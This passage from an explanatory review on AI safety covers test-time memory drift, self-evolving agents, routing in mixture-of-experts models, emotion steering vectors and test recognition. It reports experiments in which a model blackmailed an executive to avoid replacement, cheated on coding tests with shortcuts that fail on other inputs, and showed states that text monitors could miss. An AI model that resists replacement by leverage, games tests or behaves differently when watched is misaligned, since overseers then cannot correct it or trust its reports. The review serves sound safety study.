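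How long the memory lasts also affects how far the system can depart from the one that was tested. Chen and colleagues set S to zero at the start of each text. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) likewise treats such memories as "fast weights" that belong to one sequence, while the model's main weights stay fixed. A tester who has the whole text can then reproduce the behaviour. If the memory carried over between conversations, the tester would also need the earlier conversations or a copy of the memory.

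### What a reimplementation could reproduce

Google's researchers did not publish code with Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) wrote their own small version for *Titans Revisited*. They had to settle several details that the original description did not specify, such as whether predictions should use only the latest chunk of text or all chunks.

The results support the claim that the memory is useful. In a film recommendation task, adding the memory to a version with attention alone raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established recommendation model still did slightly better, at 0.45. The memory also improved the prediction of missing words in news articles. In forecasting the temperatures of electrical transformers, the memory on its own matched or beat two other methods but did not reach the accuracy reported in the original paper.

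Di Nepi and colleagues could not get the memory to learn usefully after training. They froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory's weights on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly reduced it. They suggest the frozen parts may have produced keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They also froze a pretrained language model but trained small additions to it that helped produce the keys and values, and their system improved at retrieving information from long texts.

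The reimplementation was too small to test the claims about very long texts, but it suggests that a memory can change at every step without affecting behaviour much. Counting weight changes is therefore a poor way to measure drift, and an overseer would need to measure the behaviour itself.

### Readable records instead of changing weights

A system can also use surprise to decide when to save a record, without changing the weights of its main model. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes two small systems that do this. The first classifies images with a frozen network. A separate predictor estimates the network's full description of an image from a partly hidden version, and the predictor's error measures surprise. The system stores a description of the image only if the surprise exceeds a threshold.

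During periodic "sleep" phases, the system replays the stored records to train a simple classifier. After learning 1,000 classes in 50 stages, it still classified 84.2% of images from the oldest classes correctly. Accuracy on these classes was 83.7% when the system stored every image, so filtering by surprise halved the number of records with no measurable loss of accuracy. When the system replayed only the last five stages, accuracy fell to 41.2% because the new material displaced the old.

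The second system talks to users about images and facts. When it meets something new, it can ask for an explanation and save the answer as text. A novelty score determines how it replies. The system answers confidently when the score is below 0.35, hedges between 0.35 and 0.65, and states that the subject is new to it above 0.65. Three modes with known boundaries are much easier to oversee than a set of changing weights, but the score still needed calibration. Before Mouchon adjusted it, an unfamiliar image scored 0.39, and the model began to make things up about the image instead of asking.

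Someone can read a saved explanation and correct it, which is difficult with a fact spread across a memory's weights. But Mouchon's system instructs the model to trust saved facts over its own knowledge. This let a user correct the height of Mont Blanc, but it could presumably also lead the model to prefer a user's mistake to a correct answer. Mouchon describes both systems as proofs of concept. The image results come from single runs, and the main test of lasting memory covered only 50 facts.

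### Evidence that behaviour drifts

There is little direct evidence on whether modulated plasticity makes a network less safe. The experiments on Backpropamine, ANML and Titans measured performance, not whether a model kept refusing harmful requests. The closest evidence comes from agents that save notes about past tasks and from language models that are trained further.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents built on seven language models with frozen weights. The agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in simulated homes and saved short notes on how they did them. For each new task, an agent retrieved the three most relevant notes and added them to its prompt. The researchers then gave the agents three sets of harmful tasks. Notes from a fixed set of earlier tasks increased the share of harmful tasks the agents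 carried out, for all seven models on all three sets.

A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the results for harmful web tasks when the agents kept adding notes as they worked.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
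| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

This is good evidence that the content of the notes caused most of the change. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them, and retrieving more notes made the agents less safe. In the simulated homes, the rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high, and it kept rising in runs of more than 800 steps.

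Some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than weaker caution. The researchers examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that in 0% to 39% of them, depending on the model and the tasks, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in a single coding agent. After the agent had built up a memory of strategies, its success rate on harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% and its refusal rate fell by 45%.

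In these experiments, the notes changed the agents' behaviour without changing any weights. The evidence on weight changes during use is more limited. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that briefly training models on each prompt before they answered it weakened their refusals on average, but barely affected the larger models.

There is more research on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further before releasing it again. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings, across several model families and training methods, that even harmless training data can make models less safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes much of this effect to examples with large gradients, and finds that models can learn new tasks from examples with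 moderate gradients with little loss of safety. This could matter for Titans, which learns most from inputs with large gradients, but the result may not carry over because Titans updates a separate memory rather than the main model.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of a model's outputs, however extensive, can guarantee that the model will still behave well after a single update on harmless data. Two models can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to the same update, much as sea slugs that swam equally well responded differently to the same injury. Bakman and colleagues confirmed this with language models deliberately trained to fail after an update. The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Testers could also still update a copy of the model and test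 it again.

### Resetting, logging and bounding updates

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and approvals refer to one set of weights. Once these weights change, it is unclear how much of that evidence still applies.

Resetting the weights returns a model to the state that was tested. A model reading one long document needs its memory only until the end, so resetting it afterwards loses little. But a personal assistant would lose the preferences and corrections that made its memory worthwhile. More generally, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the reuse of experience as both the reason to build such agents and the source of their additional risk. Resetting also doesn't stop weight changes from affecting behaviour before the reset. The models that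 Antonelli and colleagues tested returned to their original weights after every query, but their refusals had already weakened by the time they answered.

Logging preserves the benefits of learning and lets people investigate problems afterwards. With the delta rule, anyone who has the starting value of S and a log of every k, v and η can reconstruct the memory at any moment and restore an earlier version if necessary. However, reviewers may still miss problems in a readable log. The notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were readable and came from harmless tasks, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could have approved them all. Adding records of refusals to the agents' memory limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

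Bounding the weights limits how far they can move. In the delta-rule example, keeping S between −0.5 and 0.5 would stop the three updates at η = 0.9 from raising S to 0.999. It would also make the memory less accurate, because a value of 1 would be recalled as 0.5. Limiting η instead would only delay the change, since S still passes 0.99 after 44 updates at η = 0.1.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the original weights in which the model provably meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update would take the weights outside this region, their method moves them back inside. The guarantee holds whatever data or learning method produced the update. In tests that included small image datasets and hate-speech classification, the method prevented forgetting at least as well as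 existing methods that offer no guarantee.

This is the strongest of the three remedies where it applies, but it protects only requirements that someone can state and measure. The guarantee also has a small chance of failing because the calculation uses a limited sample of data. A very small region would leave the model little room to learn. No one has yet shown that the method works for the full range of behaviour expected of a large language model.

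For now, companies that provide language models largely avoid the problem by updating the weights every few weeks or months, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains. This lets them test each version before release, but the models adapt more slowly. An agent's notes can change after every task, without that chance for testing. For current products, the drift that Zhao and colleagues measured is therefore a more immediate concern than the drift a memory like the one in Titans might cause.

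## Routing inputs to different experts

Unlike a Titans model, whose memory changes its weights during use, a mixture-of-experts model keeps its weights constant and selects which of them to use for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes this design as the dominant choice for building larger language models, because it adds weights without adding much computation. It is therefore the most widely used way for one part of a network to determine what another part computes. Routing may make a model somewhat easier to interpret, but it can also let a model pass safety tests while the experts that produce its harmful answers remain unchanged.

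### How the router chooses

In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. Such a model is dense, because every token uses all of these weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with N smaller ones, the experts. A router gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the k experts with the highest scores run, which is why engineers call this top-k selection. The layer's output is

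y = Σ g_i E_i(x),

where x is the token's internal representation, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight that the router gives to that expert. For experts that don't run, g_i is 0.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.99 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts run. Their weights are commonly calculated by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum for the two selected experts, so g_1 = e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and g_2 ≈ 0.27. If a slightly different x raises the third score to 1.01, the third expert replaces the second, and its weight jumps from 0 to 0.27. Most of the gains in earlier sections changed smoothly, but with top-k selection the output can change abruptly when the lowest selected score and the highest unselected score are nearly tied.

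The list of weights g_1 to g_N is a modulatory signal, m, but only in a broad sense. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer and stores nothing about its earlier selections. The preceding text affects the selection only through x, which contains information that self-attention has added from that text. The layer is therefore a fixed function of x, like the unit in section one whose m depended only on its current inputs. It can't have several stable states under the same input, and the same experts stay in use only while the text keeps producing similar scores.

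Routing is easier to test than a recurrent modulator. The text determines the routing, at least when the model processes one text at a time, and anyone with access to the model can record m. But tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible values of m, since a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts has more than a trillion combinations of experts.

### Concepts in expert neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions that represent these concepts can't all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap, and reading one concept picks up traces of others. A mixture-of-experts model might need less superposition, because each expert handles only some of the tokens.

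Herbst and colleagues tested this on 12 open models, six dense and six with experts. They chose 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb, belongs to a fraction in a formula, starts a loop in a computer program or contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They then trained probes that could read only 1 to 64 neurons, picking the neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and other tokens. A concept has a neuron largely dedicated to it if a probe works well with that neuron alone, and is spread across many neurons if the probe needs dozens.

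Probes that read a single expert neuron often scored close to the maximum, while those that read a single neuron in a dense model did much worse. The gap was smaller when probes read more neurons, and experts did better in all four categories of concept (parts of speech, formulas, code and features of the text itself). To check whether the experts benefited only from a larger total number of weights, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with a related dense model, OLMo-7B. OLMoE scored clearly higher, even though both models have about seven billion weights and OLMoE uses only about one billion of them for each token.

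The models with sparser routing, which run a smaller fraction of their experts, also scored higher. Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts (25%), scored higher than the dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 (about 6%).

A toy model gives a reason to expect this trend. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained very small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of 100 numbers, many of them zero. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the others divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts represented fewer. Features in different experts also didn't interfere with one another, whereas any two features in the dense network could.

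Chaudhari and colleagues call a network "more monosemantic" when its features overlap less. This doesn't mean that each neuron stands for one concept, because features at right angles to one another can still each involve several neurons. The dense network reconstructed the lists slightly better than the networks with experts, although those with many experts came close. The dense network also used superposition to store more features in total, so the networks with experts were clearer partly because they represented less.

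### How much of the clarity comes from the router

The probes on experts worked under easier conditions than the probes on dense models. Herbst and colleagues probed each expert using only the tokens that the router had sent it, and they acknowledge this filtering. If a neuron responds to both verbs and chemical names, but the router sends chemical names to other experts, the neuron seems to respond only to verbs. This is a real advantage when the model is in use, because the neuron never receives the chemical names. But an explanation of the neuron then holds only for the tokens that the router sends it, so a complete account has to explain the router too.

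A later analysis, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), suggests that this filtering matters a great deal. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When a simple clustering algorithm, rather than the router, grouped the tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in these two models therefore came from sorting the tokens, and a researcher could sort a dense model's tokens similarly. The result may not hold for every model, since some routers depend much less on which token they receive.

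Filtering can also inflate the scores. Herbst and colleagues used the F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every positive example and raises no false alarms. A probe that labels every token as positive scores 0.67 on a sample in which half the tokens are positive. If 90% of the tokens the router sends to an expert are positive, the same probe scores 0.95 unless someone rebalances the sample.

The researchers also reported the best expert for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its layers, while OLMo-7B has only 32 feed-forward networks, so the search had far more chances to find a good probe in OLMoE. The number of experts may also explain part of the trend with sparser routing, because Mixtral has 256 and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. An average expert in Qwen3 also receives only about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, and high scores are more likely by luck in small samples. A fairer comparison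 would give both kinds of model the same number of candidates and equally large samples. Until someone makes that comparison, Herbst and colleagues' results are good evidence that many concepts have a clean neuron somewhere in a mixture-of-experts model, but weaker evidence that a typical expert neuron is much cleaner than a typical dense one.

### What individual experts do

If an expert handles a coherent set of tokens, researchers may be able to describe the whole expert instead of its neurons one at a time. Herbst and colleagues had a language model read 20 passages in which an expert had its largest effect and write a one-sentence description of what the expert does. A second language model then used the description to pick out 10 further passages of this kind from a set of 20. Across hundreds of experts in three models, most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

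Most of the experts have narrow tasks. One in OLMoE closes brackets in formulas, another completes terms from role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces and districts of Iran. A few cover a whole field, such as patents and legal documents.

Some of the descriptions were wrong in a way that could mislead an overseer. The language model described one expert as predicting verbs of achievement, but the expert also predicted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". In several of the failures that Herbst and colleagues examined, the description similarly fit the most striking passages but was too narrow for the rest. They advise treating descriptions as tentative and never relying on them alone to guarantee safety.

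They wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE to test whether each expert affected the output as described. For example, an expert that completes idioms should make "room" more likely after "We need to address the elephant in the". The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word. However, only eight experts run for each token, so this mostly confirms that the router chose the right expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but random routing would leave it out of any one token 87.5% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert runs than that they explain what it contributes.

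Even when an expert's role can be described, a piece of knowledge may be spread across the model. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) reports that disabling the ten most important attention heads lowered a measure of factual recall by less than 10% in a mixture-of-experts model and by more than 50% in a dense one. It concludes that mixture-of-experts models store knowledge in a more distributed way. This makes them more robust, but someone looking for the source of an answer may have to search more of the model.

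### The dispute over single neurons

The case for experts assumes that neurons in dense models are hard to interpret, which several researchers questioned in late 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles". It estimated that about 90% of the poles in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models "roughly similar". The essay acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and how broadly one defines a job.

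This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from the probes. A dense model might have one neuron for verbs of motion and another for verbs of speech. Each responds to one kind of verb, so both are clean by Cammarata's standard, but a single-neuron probe for verbs would do badly because neither neuron detects them all. In an expert that receives only verbs of motion, the first neuron would be enough to pass the same test.

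Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion by asking what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. These subjects have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented related concepts.

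Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons divide up a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into more readable parts. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects, on theoretical grounds, superposition in the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise.

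*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study, examined the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A language model given short descriptions of neurons could also predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts.

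The 7.8% figure leaves out a shared expert that runs for every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculated that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Across 23 models allowed the same rise in error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Readable neurons therefore make a large model easier to study piece by piece, but tracing everything behind even one token is still a very large task.

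### Safety training and the router

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it further on examples of refusal. In a mixture-of-experts model, this training can change the experts, the router or both. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training, which adjusts all the weights, can work by teaching the router to send harmful prompts to experts that already behave safely, while the experts that produce harmful answers barely change. When they restored the original routing in models trained this way, the safety gains collapsed.

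As long as the router avoids the uncorrected experts during tests, their behaviour is a hidden mode. Liang and colleagues warn that unfamiliar prompts could make the router use them again. Changing the routing made the model safer, much as retraining only the modulator gave Costacurta and colleagues' system a new behaviour while its main network stayed the same. Retraining the router for another purpose, such as spreading work more evenly among the experts, could undo the improvement.

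Liang and colleagues designed a training method, RASA, to correct the experts themselves. It starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful intent, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. The method has two steps, which it repeats in turn:

1. Keep the router constant and train only the experts that are more active on the prompts the model answered, so that they produce refusals too.
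2. Keep the experts constant and train the router to treat both prompts in a pair alike.

The second step is necessary because the first changes the representations that later routers receive, which can lead them to send more harmless questions to the retrained experts. When the researchers left out the second step, one model wrongly refused more harmless questions, with an increase of 12 percentage points in one test.

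After RASA, OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral refused nearly all harmful prompts in single exchanges. The method also worked on longer conversations of a kind not used in training, and the models kept their general abilities. The retrained experts ran almost as often as before, so the improvement came from changing what these experts do rather than from avoiding them. RASA finds the experts to retrain using a limited set of prompts, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave others uncorrected. They also relied on another language model to judge whether each answer was harmless.

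The choice of experts has proved an unreliable marker of refusal. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) found that most experts in Mixtral process both harmless and harmful prompts. Neuron activity may be more useful to an overseer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

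### Outputs that depend on other people's requests

Providers process many requests together in a batch to make better use of their hardware. If the batch affects the routing, m depends on the other requests as well as the text, so a tester who controls every word of a prompt still doesn't control m.

*DiFR* (2025) explains that the experts a token uses can depend on the other texts the server is processing at the same time. This can happen directly when each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from a batch. If other requests fill an expert, a token may have to go elsewhere. Standard top-k selection has no such limit, so each token gets its k highest-scoring experts whatever the rest of the batch contains.

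The batch can also affect the output through rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so change the result slightly. Dense models have this problem too, even when they always choose the most likely token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can also decide a near tie between two experts, as in the example with scores of 1 and 0.99. The effect is then much larger than the rounding error.

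Researchers have measured this only on a small scale. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one prompt in five different batches. The dense model, Qwen3-8B, produced two answers, and the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced four. The first difference appeared at token 58 in the dense model and at token 13 in the mixture-of-experts model. When the researchers repeated the comparison five times, however, the dense model produced only one answer and the mixture-of-experts model produced two. The results are consistent with routing making a model more sensitive to its batch, but one prompt and two models are too few to show how large the effect is. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which surveys the low-level programs that run these calculations, found confirmed cases of batch dependence in other types of program, but only features that could cause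 it in mixture-of-experts programs.

A tester can also easily miss the effect. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) measured how often the batch changed the margin by which a small dense model preferred one token to another. With 384-token texts, it did so at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16 and never in batches of 32. With 512-token texts, it never did so at any batch size. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

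Engineers can remove the rounding effect with programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *DiFR*, this gives identical results as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same. The programs are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in tokens per second for Llama-3 models in one popular serving system. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that this slows every request, including those that don't need a reproducible answer. The slowdown is easier to justify for safety tests and incident investigations, where speed matters less, but a test run this way may not reproduce what users receive from a faster system.

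These programs would not help if the selection rule depended on other requests. *XShare* (2026) proposes choosing experts for a whole batch together, to reduce the number that the hardware has to load. With ordinary selection, a batch of 32 tokens uses 62% of all experts, and a batch of 64 uses 95%. A provider might find the saving worthwhile, but one person's request could then change which experts process another's, even with exact arithmetic. To reproduce an answer, an investigator would need a record of the routing or of the whole batch, including other people's texts.

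## Internal states that change a language model's conduct

Engineers design a router to choose what the rest of a network computes, but a language model can learn something that works like a modulator without being designed to. After training, a single direction in its internal activity may shift many kinds of behaviour at once, and inspecting the model's design would not reveal that direction. Researchers have looked closely at directions that represent emotions and at a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Both can change what a model does while its written output looks normal.

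### How a direction can act as a modulator

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which holds thousands of numbers for each token. Let h be this list of numbers. A direction v is another list of the same length, scaled so that its overall size is one, and h·v measures how much of v the activity contains. Steering changes this amount:

h_new = h + s·N·v,

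where s is the strength of the steering and N is the average size of h in that layer. If a unit that reads the stream has input weights w, its input changes from w·h to w·h + s·N·(w·v). Every unit whose weights overlap with v therefore receives a constant shift, and one number, s, controls all of these shifts. The modulatory signal in the 2018 network moved its units' activation functions in a similar way.

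Such a shift, like a gain, can turn a unit that computes AND into one that computes OR. In a language model, the modulatory signal m would be the amount of v that the earlier layers have added to the residual stream, and the later layers would be the main network. But the modulatory part of the model and the main network have no clear border between them, because the weights that set m are also used for other computations. Researchers have to find v before they can record or clamp m.

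### Finding 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. They then averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

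v_e = (average over the stories about e) − (average over all the emotions).

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common, such as the style of short fiction. Some unrelated influences remained, so the researchers also found the main directions along which activity varied in emotionally neutral texts and removed them from every vector.

The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one set of prompts, which differed only in the dose, a user reported taking a painkiller. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors also form a pattern that resembles human ratings of emotions, ranging from pleasant to unpleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because much simpler language tools might produce a similar pattern.

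To find out whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the 4,032 answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to have higher ratings when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (correlation 0.71), and lower ratings when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

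To test whether the vectors influence the model's choices or only correlate with them, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over a rival half the time, it would choose that activity about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

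They repeated this with 35 vectors, chosen to cover both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations with the ratings. A vector's original correlation predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85, or about 72% of the variation), though choosing vectors this way tends to raise the figure. The result is still good evidence that the vectors help determine the model's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence about moods, because the steering acted only on the words describing certain options and could have made those options seem more or less attractive without changing the model's general state.

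### Blackmail and cheating

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of its study, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, gives the new rates as 72% and zero. The 22% baseline does not apply to the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

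Increasing an emotion did not always increase the same behaviour. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which lost it its leverage. A tester who compared only the lowest and highest levels of "anger" would have missed the peak in blackmail between them. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail.

The other test used programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. It noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once its code passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate"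 increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

The choice of vector affected whether the change was visible in the text. When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model cheated with obvious outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no sign of emotion and the reasoning seemed composed and methodical. Someone monitoring the text for emotional language could have missed these cases. Anyone who examined the code could still have found the shortcut, but they could not have learned from the text beforehand that the model was in a state that made cheating more likely.

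These experiments show that the vectors can change the model's conduct, but not how much of the blackmail without steering was due to the "desperate" vector. Steering may push the vector's activity further than an ordinary prompt would.

### Emotions that follow the text

The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage or to the text the model is about to write. When the model writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's own when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in the model's activity and found no evidence of one. A neuromodulator, by contrast, can go on affecting a cell for minutes after its release, and the modulator in Costacurta and colleagues' network also changes slowly.

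The change can be abrupt. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity just before the reply (correlation 0.11). The later activity better predicted the emotion in the reply (correlation 0.87) than the earlier activity did (0.59).

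Earlier text can still have an effect. In one pair of prompts, a user described the same anniversary party but had first written that the marriage was going either badly or well. The model's later layers continued to differ even while it read identical words about the party. A transformer doesn't need a lasting state for this, because self-attention lets it consult its activity at every earlier token. The two arrangements can be written as

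slow modulator: m_t = k·m_(t−1) + (effect of the current input)

language model: m_t = g(all the text so far).

If k is 0.9, a signal of 1 is still 0.35 ten steps later, even if nothing in the new input relates to it. In the language model, m may drop to zero in the next sentence or stay high for as long as the earlier text remains relevant. Deleting that text also removes its influence.

As with routing, the text determines m, so a tester doesn't face an unknown starting state but still needs a transcript that produces the state being tested. "Desperate" became active after repeated failures, and also late in a long programming session, when the model detected that it was running out of tokens. A test with one short task might produce neither situation.

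A lasting state could still exist even though none was found. The vectors came from stories that expressed emotions openly, and a different method might detect something more persistent. Training the model to be an assistant did have a lasting effect, making vectors such as "broody" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. But that change is in the weights, so it is present in every test of the finished model.

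### The same steering in different models

Jeong's results suggest that an overseer could not take a safe level of "desperate" from one model and use it for others. Jeong steered nine small models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, towards several emotions, always at a strength of 0.02 to 0.03 times the size of the model's activity. Every model responded in the expected direction, but the shift in the target emotion's activity ranged from 16 in one version of Llama-3.2 to 7,591 in one version of Gemma-3.

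Jeong attributes most of this difference to the geometry of the models' activity. For 20 neutral factual sentences, the average similarity between the activity patterns was 0.69 in Llama-3.2 and 0.99 in Gemma-3, where 1 means they all point in the same direction. Gemma-3's patterns hardly differ in direction, whatever the text, so a small push can produce a large reading. The units probably matter too, because Jeong scaled each push to the size of the model's activity, and a model whose activity has larger values would show larger shifts. In either case, a reading of 7,591 doesn't mean Gemma-3 represents happiness hundreds of times more strongly.

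The shift was also a poor guide to the effect on the text. Llama-3.2 had the smallest shifts, yet at a strength of 0.05 the text from one version became incoherent, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 15 to 1,870. In GPT-2, the change came suddenly. When Jeong steered an aggressive passage towards calm, a separate emotion classifier put the probability of anger at 0.945 at a strength of 0.01 and 0.041 at 0.02. An overseer would have to measure such thresholds separately for each model.

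Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, also found that the effects can change direction. They steered Qwen3-8B by how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is and how much control it implies, rather than by individual emotions. Steering affected the model's reasoning, writing, safety and behaviour as an agent, and intermediate values often gave the best results. Some settings improved both ability and safety. In agents, small biases built up over a series of decisions. A state that comes and goes with the text can therefore have lasting consequences, because each decision becomes part of the situation the agent faces next.

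None of these experiments shows that a model has emotions of its own. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they represent the concept of an emotion, whoever is feeling it. GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, can be steered in the same way, though few people would conclude that it has feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour like those of an emotional person, and state that these don't imply subjective experience.

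### Recognising a test

Emotions can arise both in tests and in ordinary use, but a model's recognition of a test is more troublesome because the test itself causes it. If a model behaves differently whenever its activity represents the situation as a test, testing will not reveal its ordinary behaviour. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not help, since each would put the model in the same state.

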